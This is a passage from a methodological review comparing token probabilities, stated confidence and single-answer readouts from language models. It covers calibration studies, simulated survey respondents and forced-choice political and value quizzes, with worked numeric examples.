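On a multiple-choice question about Sam's chance of anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. The researchers then wrote the start of a reply, stopping just before the name of Sam's most likely condition, and the model gave "anxiety" a token probability of 99.08%. As it continued the reply, the model calculated both percentages correctly but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

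Putting 99% on burnout would have been a good prediction, but the model put 99% on anxiety, and an argmax readout would have recorded the same mistake. Mondal and colleagues found this pattern in many of their tests on ten open-weight models. The models often answered questions about probabilities correctly but favored an unlikely outcome when completing a text. Mondal and colleagues ideally want token probabilities to equal the true likelihoods, a standard Wagner and Abend would reject. But a predictor can also fairly be judged on whether the outcome it ranks highest is the most likely one.

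Models' stated probabilities can also differ from their own choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used the token probabilities of a model's choices to estimate a demand curve, which shows how demand changes with price. Asking the model to state its choice probabilities instead produced a markedly different curve. The paper suggests that models may be unable to put these probabilities into words, just as people struggle to say exactly how strong their preferences are. A researcher who wants to know what a model will choose should therefore observe its choices.

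### One belief in many phrasings

A token probability applies to a particular string of words, but the same belief can be phrased in many ways. A model that expects heads might write "heads" or "the coin landed on heads", and the probability is split between them, as it is between "yes" and "sure" in Keeling and Street's example.

Formatting can have the same effect. On the hospital questions, Mistral Small 24B gave an average of 25% of its probability to text outside the expected answers, largely to asterisks that would have made the diagnosis bold. On the dice questions, the figure was below about 2% for all ten models. Dividing by the total probability of the expected answers hides this probability, so researchers who do so should report how much they removed.

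Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. An answer with five tokens at 0.9 each gets 0.59, while one with ten such tokens gets 0.35. *If Probable, Then Acceptable* (2025) notes that the probability of a sentence depends on its length, its exact wording and how the model splits it into tokens. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which would be 0.9 for both answers. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the result is no longer the probability that the model will write the answer.

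### Reasoning before the answer

Token probabilities read after a chain of reasoning reflect only the doubt that remains at the end of it. To capture the rest, a researcher has to sample many chains and count their final answers.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in three open-weight model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It found one direction in the activations that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another that tracked its stated confidence. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between these two stayed below 0.04, so the model's stated confidence depended little on its internal information about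 its own accuracy. Reasoning may also affect stated probabilities.

When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. These extremes come from different layers of the network, so they overstate the contrast within any one layer. But the similarity was negative in every layer when the model did both tasks together.

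Miao and Ungar conclude that it is better to ask for confidence in a separate run. Their evidence comes from small models. More capable models may behave differently, since Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability was much more informative for the best models than for weak ones.

### Round numbers, ceilings and changes of language

A stated number is also a kind of categorical answer. When a model writes "95%", the answer doesn't show how likely the model was to write "90%" or "80%" instead. The model may also give the same few numbers again and again.

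Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) measured this clustering in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model gave only eight different confidence values across the dataset, and more than half of its answers were at exactly 95%. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up 45% to 93% of the scores, depending on how the researchers obtained the stated confidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

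When stated probabilities cluster at a few values, users have few confidence cutoffs to choose from. Suppose a company wants the model to label only the reviews it is confident about and leave the rest to people. The company could reach an accuracy of 97.9% by leaving 23.6% of the reviews to people. To reach 98%, it would have to leave them 39.7%, because the model stated no confidence values in between.

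The researchers' remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits themselves. Suppose a model writes "95", but gave the first digit a probability of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, and the second digit 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The weighted number is

10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 91

This calculation treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. On the film reviews, it produced 630 values in place of the eight, and the company could reach 98% accuracy by leaving out 28.1% of the reviews. The table compares several readouts for the same model, averaged over the four datasets.

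| Readout | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.48 | 0.223 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.57 | 0.296 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.62 | 0.283 |
| Stated probability | 0.66 | 0.235 |
| Stated probability, weighted by digit | 0.67 | 0.234 |

Weighting the digits made the numbers finer but barely changed their ECE. Random numbers had the lowest ECE in the table even though they contain no information, an example of the weakness of ECE described earlier. Asking the model for its two best guesses, each with a probability, did better than any readout in the table, with an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.202.

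Many models also state very high confidence whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, reported close to maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on its token probabilities. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on repeated sampling, but that score is the number of correct answers among ten samples. Computing it requires the answer key, so the result doesn't show how well agreement among samples would work in practice.

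In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli trained the model to state higher confidence on questions it had answered correctly more often. The AUROC rose to 0.77. The model's stated confidence had almost always been high, but after training it was nearly always either 5% or 95%, which is close to a yes-or-no answer. The model was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%.

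Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three of them on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most were high even when the answer was wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty, the combination described earlier with a weight of 1. This lowered its ECE, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

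The cause lies in how this kind of training works. The model learns only from the numbers it actually writes. If πᵢ is the probability of writing number i, uᵢ is the expected reward for it and J is the average reward over all numbers, the push towards number i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.30. If it writes 0.30 only 1% of the time, training pushes it towards 0.30 about 25 times more weakly than if it wrote each number half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples spread evenly over many confidence levels. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under all five training methods they tested.

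The scale in the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested several scales, including 0 to 100, 0 to 10, and 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all. Answers from GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick clustered strongly on round numbers on the 0 to 100 scale, and other scales changed the pattern. If a small change in the requested format changes the distribution of answers, the exact numbers partly reflect the format.

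Stated confidence can also be less reliable when the questions are not in English. Grimbly tested seven models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, with the instructions always in English. In English, stated and token probabilities had about the same ECE. In the African languages, stated probabilities had a higher ECE (0.561 versus 0.429) and ranked answers less well (AUROC of 0.54 versus 0.60). The models chose the same option under both prompts on only 73% of the African-language questions, so part of the difference in calibration may come from the answers themselves.

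AUROCs in English (0.71 for stated and 0.82 for token probabilities) were much higher than in the African languages, but the models also found the English questions easier. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When the comparison instead used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but accuracy was still lower in the African languages. The results therefore can't establish whether the models are worse at judging their answers in those languages or just find the questions harder.

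### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) tested how much the choice of prompt could affect a comparison between stated and token probabilities. They paired five open-weight models with four question sets, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They asked each model for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Keeping the guess, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong mark fixed, they then measured the guess's token probability after different texts.

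| Text before the guess | Average token probability | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probabilities were the same throughout, with an average ECE of 0.433 and AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities therefore ranked answers worse than stated probabilities after the bare question but better after the original prompt.

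The average ECE hardly changed because large changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Kim and Kang calculated the gap between the ECE of the stated probabilities and that of the token probabilities in each setting. With the bare question, the average size of this gap was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt changed the gap by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself, and reversed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings. The method with the better AUROC also changed in 8 settings, counting only changes that the margins of error supported.

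The reversals under ECE depend largely on accuracy. The average token probability was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, but above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Raising the token probabilities improves calibration if a model is usually right and worsens it if the model is usually wrong. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%.

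Raising all the scores together can't change their order, so it can't explain the change in AUROC. The original prompt must have changed which answers looked more probable than others, and it improved the ranking in all 20 settings.

To find out which words mattered, Kim and Kang added parts of the original prompt one at a time. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the average token probability from 0.185 to 0.562 even without a request for confidence. This is probably because a bare question allows many phrasings, including full sentences, and the instruction rules most of them out. The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking.

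A token probability is also higher for whatever answer the model gave under the same prompt. Kim and Kang compared each guess with the answer the same model gave to a different prompt. After the bare question, the two answers had almost the same token probability on average. After the prompt that had produced the guess, the guess's probability was 0.187 higher.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in models without instruction training. It was much smaller when the models could see the options and answered with a letter, changing the ECE gap by an average of 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. The problem may therefore be smaller in surveys and exams, which usually use letters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

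To see what affects stated probabilities, they also gave models an answer and had them write only its probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models stated 0.114 more confidence in the main version of the correct answer than in the first listed alternative, so the stated probability for the same belief can depend on how the answer is written. Across all the questions, correct answers got only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On questions a model had got wrong, it stated 0.044 more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer.

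### Why earlier comparisons disagree

The best-known early studies measured different things. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, then showed it the answer and read the probability of the token "True". This token probability applies to the model's judgment about the answer, not to the words of the answer.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than a model's answer probabilities. They estimated the answer probabilities from ten sampled answers because they couldn't see the models' token probabilities. Grimbly notes that the result was clearest for closed models on English questions, and mixed for the one open-weight model, Llama 2 70B Chat.

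Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions. Ni and colleagues used a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain, and found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence on less common questions. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

Kim and Kang's experiment shows that such differences in method can reverse a result even when the model, questions and answers are identical. They also reviewed 15 measurement methods from 12 published comparisons. Only 11 of the 15 descriptions specified which text came before the answer, and only 7 specified how the researchers combined the token probabilities, though this didn't apply to some methods. The studies also used different models and questions, so the review doesn't prove that the choice of prompt caused the disagreements. But a claim that one method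 is better calibrated means little unless the researchers report the full prompt.

Wagner and Abend argue that neither token probabilities nor stated probabilities are better overall, because a predictor's token probabilities and a reporter's stated probabilities have different targets. They see Tian's result as expected under their theory. Kim and Kang's AUROC results complicate this view, since token probabilities read after the original prompt ranked answers slightly better than stated ones. Token probabilities can therefore help in deciding which answers to check first, even if they are the wrong numbers to report as a belief.

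### When a graded readout improves a total

Unlike a categorical answer, even an imperfect graded readout can indicate which items a model is unsure about, as long as its AUROC is above 0.5. It can show which items lie near a cut-off and whether a gap between two groups comes from a few borderline cases.

Getting a total right is harder, because the level of the probabilities matters as well as their order. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 80 questions and "no" to 20, and states 95% confidence each time. Its average credence in "yes" appears to be

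0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%

The discretization bias then looks like only three points. If the model is right 70% of the time on both kinds of answer, the average should be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62%, and the real bias is 18 points. Replacing the categorical answers with stated numbers would leave most of the distortion in place while making the total look more carefully measured.

Clustering can also create a new cut-off problem. More than half of Qwen3-32B's confidence scores on the film reviews were exactly 95%, so counting answers "above 95%" as confident would give a very different total from counting those at "95% or more".

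On factual questions, researchers can correct the level by using questions with known answers. In the example above, they would find that answers stated at 95% are right 70% of the time, and use 70% instead. Grimbly used this kind of correction to reduce the ECE of token probabilities in African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. It did not change the order of the answers, so it did not help identify the wrong ones. The correction also has to be fitted with the same prompt it will be used on. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction to token probabilities from one prompt and applied it to those from another, the Brier score was worse in all 20 settings than with a correction fitted to the right prompt.

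Opinion questions have no correct answers to use for this correction, but a researcher can still measure the average probability of each option under each of several prompts that ask for the same thing. If those averages differ more from one another than from the argmax total, switching to a graded readout has only replaced the effect of argmax with the effect of the prompt.

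## Simulated survey respondents: single answers against full distributions

Researchers can check a model's predictions of people's opinions against a real survey. In many studies, they give a language model a short description of a person, including details such as age, education and political party, and ask how that person would answer a survey question. They repeat this for hundreds of people and add up the answers. Marketers and political scientists use these simulated respondents, or "silicon samples", to test questionnaires and sometimes to replace human respondents.

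Studies that simulate survey respondents usually record one answer per described person. Even if a model's probabilities exactly matched how people of each description answer, these single answers could not reproduce the population's distribution of answers.

### Variation within a profile

People who fit the same description often disagree. Suppose half of a company's staff are managers, and everyone rates the statement "I look forward to changes at work" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A model knows only whether each person is a manager, and its probabilities are exactly right:

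| Answer | Managers | Other staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.35 |
| Variance | 0.89 | 1.36 | 1.43 |

Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. For the whole staff it has two parts:

total variance = variance between the profile means + average variance within profiles

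1.43 = 0.30 + 1.13

Only 21% of the variance lies between the two profiles. The rest comes from disagreement among managers and among other staff. The next table compares three readouts of the same probabilities.

| Readout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance | Share of variance between profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (expected) | 5% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1.43 | 21% |
| Top category (argmax) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
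| Rounded mean | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 100% |

Argmax and rounding both remove all variation within a profile and can distort the variation between profiles. Argmax puts managers two points above other staff, although the means differ by only 1.1, so the variance between profiles rises from 0.30 to 1.00. The total spread then looks fairly realistic, but in the simulated company a person's job fully determines their opinion.

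Recording one answer per simulated person loses less information when the person's profile predicts the answer well. For example, it loses little if nearly everyone in a party votes for its candidate.

### Fourteen models and one questionnaire

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tests different readouts on decision models, a class of language models that became available through a common interface in September and October 2026. A decision model reads a description and a list of questions, then returns a probability for every point on each answer scale instead of writing text. Researchers can therefore apply several readouts to the same output.

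The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. The researchers gave fourteen decision models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with eleven fields such as age, education, position and size of employer. One profile described a 22-year-old woman with a university degree and less than a year of work experience. For the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", a model called Jev 1.13 gave "never" 1%, "rarely" 15%, "sometimes" 53%, "often" 30% and "always" 1%. The mean is 3.15, so rounding the mean or taking the top category gives "sometimes" and discards the other 47%.

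To compare simulated and human answers, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far two distributions, P and Q, are from their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the company example, the divergence from the true distribution is 0.27 for the top-category answers and 0.32 for the rounded means, even though the model's probabilities are perfect.

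Across the fourteen decision models, rounded answers had an average divergence of 0.218 to 0.411 from the human answers. Averaging the probabilities over the 100 profiles instead cut the divergence by more than half for every model, to between 0.037 and 0.156. Random draws also restored most of the missing spread, with divergences of about 0.04 to 0.17.

Rounding removed answers at the ends of the scale in particular. The employees chose the lowest or highest point 27% of the time, but twelve of the fourteen models did so 8% of the time or less after their answers were rounded.

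The human data have been public since 2020, so the models may have seen them in training. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not test for this directly, but they asked 13 of the models the same questions without any profile. For 12 of the 13, the resulting probabilities were further from the human answers than the average over real profiles. Simple recall of the published totals would not produce that pattern.

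### The same probabilities, different scores

The researchers also gave each simulated sample an overall score from 0 to 1. It combines the match in answer shares (25% of the score), the pattern of correlations between items (25%), the internal consistency of one scale (20%), a mediation effect (20%) and differences between demographic groups (10%). The mediation effect is the extent to which attitudes to change are linked to performance through engagement at work. The table shows the scores of four of the models.

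| Model | Rounded mean | Top category | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.681 | 0.786 | 0.700 |
| Decider v1 27B | 0.659 | 0.560 | 0.519 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.761 |
| Clef Flash | 0.554 | 0.622 | 0.688 |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored 47 ordinary language models on the same survey. Jev would rank 27th among them if its answers were rounded means and 5th if they were its most probable categories, although its probabilities are the same in both cases.

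The improvement is weak evidence that the top category is the better readout for Jev. Jev's mediation component rose from 0.498 to 0.972, which accounts for 0.095 of the 0.105 gain. That component is very noisy with 100 respondents. Its standard error for Jev was 0.17, and two samples of 100 real people scored only 0.56 on it when compared with each other. The top category wasn't consistently best for the other models either. It gave the best score for five models, the random draw for six and the rounded mean for three.

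A researcher who tries all three readouts and reports the best one can therefore make a model look better than it is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend that researchers choose the readout before scoring and report which one they chose.

### Why random draws weaken correlations

Random draws restored the spread of answers, but they weakened the pattern of correlations between items for all fourteen models. For seven of them, the correlation component fell by more than half.

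A real person's answers are correlated partly for reasons that no profile records, as when someone who enjoys their job gives high ratings on many items. If a program draws each answer separately, the answers are correlated only through the profile. Suppose the company's staff rate two statements, and the probabilities in the first table apply to both. Separate draws produce a correlation of 0.21 between the two items, the same as the share of variance between profiles. Argmax produces a correlation of 1, because every manager answers "4" twice and everyone else answers "2" twice. If the correlation among the real staff is 0.6, separate draws understate it and argmax overstates it.

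In the Lithuanian survey, the profiles explain very little of how people answered. The researchers fitted a regression to predict answers from the profile fields, using the 163 employees whose profiles they had not given to the models. Differences between people made up only 1.2% of the variance in its predictions. A regression on so few people may miss some real differences, but this share was 2 to 25 times as large for the decision models. Their probabilities exaggerated the differences between people before any readout was applied.

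An ordinary language model writes all 68 answers in one reply, so each answer can depend on earlier ones. Most of these models reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model did, but their answers were too consistent. The average correlation between items was 0.36 for the median model, compared with 0.22 for the employees.

A separate distribution for each question is thus enough to estimate how many people agree with each statement. To study how answers to different questions are related, a researcher also needs to know which answers occur together.

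### Predicting what one person will say

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also treated each set of probabilities as a forecast of the matching employee's answer. They scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for ordered scales. It applies the Brier score to the chance that the answer is at most 1, at most 2 and so on, so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. For comparison, they forecast each employee's answer from how often the other 163 employees had chosen each option.

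All fourteen models did worse than this simple forecast, by 6% to 55%. Their rounded answers, treated as certain forecasts, did 48% to 105% worse. A forecast that gave every option the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the survey, did only 42% worse, so it beat every model's rounded answers.

The regression on the profile fields beat the simple forecast by only 1.0%, so there was little to gain from using them. A model given these profiles could describe the workforce well and still be almost unable to predict a particular employee's answer.

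### Asking for one answer or for percentages

Most researchers use ordinary chat models, which can give a single answer or a percentage for each option. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared the two formats on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The table shows each format's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers.

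| Model | US, single answer | US, percentages | World, single answer | World, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

Percentages came closer to the human totals in every comparison. However, the figures leave out invalid replies. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to produce usable percentages for 57% of the US questions and 85% of the international ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 40% of the international questions.

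Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in answers each demographic attribute explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Single answers could produce part of this exaggeration on their own, as they did in the company example, where the share rose from 21% to 100%. But the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave percentages. On the US questions, the median excess for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with percentages. The answer format is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and the decision models' exaggerated differences between people also suggest this.

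A cut-off may also widen the most extreme gaps, as described earlier. One international survey question asks whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each education group that answered towards the high end of the scale. The shares differed by less than 5 percentage points among real people and by 74 points in the simulation.

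*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of eight methods of getting answers from ten open-weight models, based on 32 million simulated answers. Three of their four surveys asked how people had voted, and the fourth asked Americans about social and cultural change. The researchers simulated each person separately and then averaged the results within groups, such as women or the residents of one state. When a method gave a single answer, they gave that answer a probability of 100%.

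The next table compares four of the methods with reading the first token's probabilities. The figures are differences in total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and human distributions to match. Negative figures are improvements.

| Method | US vote, 2016 (points) | German vote, 2017 (points) | German vote, 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer in a fixed format | +4.5 | −16.5 | −28.7 |
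| Percentages in a fixed format | −2.8 | −21.9 | −29.6 |
| Free text, then sorted into one option | +7.2 | −17.4 | −30.6 |
| Free text, then turned into percentages | +3.8 | −21.6 | −31.9 |

Only one of the four US differences, the +7.2, was statistically significant. Percentages in a fixed format fit groups best on three of the four surveys, including the one on social change. But on the German votes, single answers were also far better than token probabilities, so a graded readout can be much worse than a categorical one. Single answers may lose less information there because a profile predicts votes better than it predicts attitudes to work.

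Token probabilities were also less stable. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and replaced their wording with letters, then checked whether each person's most likely answer stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with percentages and 0.74 with single answers.

Single answers in a fixed format predicted individuals best on all three election surveys. The best method for individuals may therefore not be the best for totals. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a similar conflict when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict how much confidence 340 Americans had in federal oversight of vaccine safety. Formal, survey-style prompts raised the model's agreement with individual answers but moved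 the predicted totals further from the real ones.

### Mongolia and the advantage of flat percentages

Stated percentages are also biased, because models tend to spread them too evenly. Liu and colleagues found that stated percentages and token probabilities had different top answers on 37% of questions. They also showed how the even spread can produce a misleading match between a model and a country. They asked the open-weight model OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming any country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the model's percentages. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training.

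Mongolians spread their survey answers almost evenly over the options, so any flat distribution will match them well. The table compares the model's alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match, with the scores for giving every option the same percentage.

| Country | OLMo's percentages | Equal percentages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
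| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

OLMo's alignment scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, but its percentages improve on a baseline of equal percentages for every answer by much more for the United States. Reporting only the alignment score hides this difference.

Flatness also helps explain why percentages do so well in comparisons. When Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer as a typical person from each country, the percentages had alignment scores of 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for token probabilities. The percentages scored higher mainly because their spread was more realistic. The top answers under the two methods were about equally close to the most common human answer.

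Liu and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the two distributions:

combined = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

They chose the weight w so that the combined distribution would usually have the same top answer as the token probabilities. Across six models and three surveys, the share of questions with the same top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from the human answers also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. Under the combined distribution, Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo. The combined distribution is useful for describing how a model will answer when it plays a respondent. A researcher who only wants to estimate the population's answers would do better with the stated percentages.

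### When the mode is not to blame

Huang and Lee provide the clearest evidence that a narrow set of answers can have causes other than an argmax-like readout. They gave three models six facts about each of 340 Americans and asked how strongly that person agreed, on a five-point scale, that vaccines are safe. They ran each prompt ten times and recorded the most frequent answer.

Among the real respondents, 70% agreed, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed and 4% disagreed. When Huang and Lee took the mode of GPT-5.4-mini's runs for each person, every simulated respondent agreed, 68% of them strongly. The variance of these answers was 0.26 times that of the human answers. When they instead picked one run at random for each person, the ratio was 0.27. On the question about federal oversight, the ratio was 0.24 with the mode and 0.27 with single runs. They concluded that taking the mode had not caused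 the low variance.

The conclusion holds for this study, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers set the temperature to 0.2, which raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling. If a model gives 45% to "strongly agree", 35% to "agree" and 20% to "neither", this setting changes them to 77%, 22% and 1%. The neutral answer almost disappears before the researchers take a mode, so a single run is already close to argmax.

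GPT-5.4-mini's answers varied more between runs than those of the other two models. On a measure of agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.60 on vaccine safety and 0.77 on federal oversight, while the other two scored at least 0.97. Its single runs therefore often differed from the mode, but this had little effect on the spread. If all its answers on vaccine safety fall into the two agreement categories, which are one point apart, the variance ratio can't exceed about 0.30, however much the answers vary between runs.

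Compression also had exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a variance ratio of 1.64 on vaccine safety, because it predicted that 34% of people would disagree. Huang and Lee also took the most likely category for each person from a conventional regression on the same six facts, which gave a ratio of 0.71. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models usually exaggerated the most popular answers in an international survey, but Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly.

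Other evidence suggests that a higher temperature would often make little difference. Chen and colleagues ran their single-answer prompts twice at a temperature of 1. On the US questions, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed between runs. On a two-option question, a change rate of 1.1% would mean the model chooses its preferred answer about 99.4% of the time. By contrast, reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of answers.

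Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same problem in a larger set of models. They used data from 31 ordinary language models that had simulated up to 30 of the Lithuanian employees 20 times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. The repeated answers varied much less than the answers of different employees. They typically predicted each person's answer 57% worse than the answer frequencies of other employees did, compared with 78% worse for a single answer. Most of the missing variation was therefore absent from the models' replies themselves, and collecting more replies recovered only a little of it.

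Asking for percentages may recover more of the distribution, as it did in Chen and colleagues' study. Huang and Lee did not test this on GPT-5.4-mini, and they say their conclusions do not extend to that method.

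## Forced choices and claims about models' politics and values

Many studies ask a language model for its own opinions instead of those of a described person. Researchers give it a political quiz or a list of moral dilemmas, score the answers and report, for example, that it leans left or values honesty above privacy. No survey can show whether such a score is right, and the score can depend heavily on which answers the researchers allowed and what they recorded.

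### How 60 slight leans become an extreme score

Suppose a political quiz has 60 items, each with one left-wing and one right-wing answer. When the model can also reply "it depends", it gives that reply 80% probability, the left-wing answer 11% and the right-wing answer 9%. Suppose also that removing "it depends" keeps the other two answers in the same proportion, so they rise to 55% and 45%. The score is the percentage of left-wing answers minus the percentage of right-wing ones.

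| Answers allowed | What the researcher records | Left | Right | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides only | Top answer | 60 | 0 | – | +100 |
| Two sides only | Average probability | 33 | 27 | – | +10 |
| Two sides or "it depends" | Average probability | 6.6 | 5.4 | 48 | +2 |
| Two sides or "it depends" | Top answer | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The model's lean is the same in every row. Forcing a choice raises the score from 2 to 10, and argmax raises it from 10 to 100. Sampling one forced answer per item would give +10 on average, but about 18% of runs would score as right-wing by chance.

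Argmax can also make a habit of giving a particular answer look like a political lean. Suppose a model has no political lean but gives "no" a probability of 55% on every agree-or-disagree item. If "no" is the left-wing answer on 40 of the 60 items, argmax records 40 left-wing and 20 right-wing answers, for a score of +33.

Questionnaire designers guard against a habit of answering "no" by making "no" the left-wing answer on half of the items. But under argmax, a balanced questionnaire can hide a real political lean. Suppose a model answers 60 yes-or-no items, and each answer starts at 50%. The model's politics add 5 points to the probability of the left-wing answer, and its habit adds 10 points to "no". The left-wing answer then has a probability of 65% on the items where it is "no" and 45% on the rest. Argmax records 30 answers for each side, which gives a score of zero. The average probabilities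 are 55% for the left-wing answer and 45% for the right-wing answer, which gives a score of +10.

### What models choose when they can stay neutral

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. It measured stated preferences by asking which of two values mattered more in the abstract, and revealed preferences by posing dilemmas in which each action served different values. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", these neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model.

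A forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of those cases. But the neutral percentages are also counts of single answers. Decoding was deterministic, so a model that only slightly favored "depends" on every pair could still appear 100% neutral.

The neutral option also affected whether models seemed to act on their stated values. When Llama 3.1 405B was forced to choose both in stating its preferences and in acting, the two resulting rankings of values had a correlation of about 0.2. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers only for stated preferences, the correlation rose to about 0.7, probably because the weakest preferences dropped out. When they allowed neutral answers for both, it fell to around zero or below for many models. The rankings excluded neutral answers, so this fall may mainly reflect how few answers remained. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a model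 that is neutral on 95% of them expresses a preference on only six.

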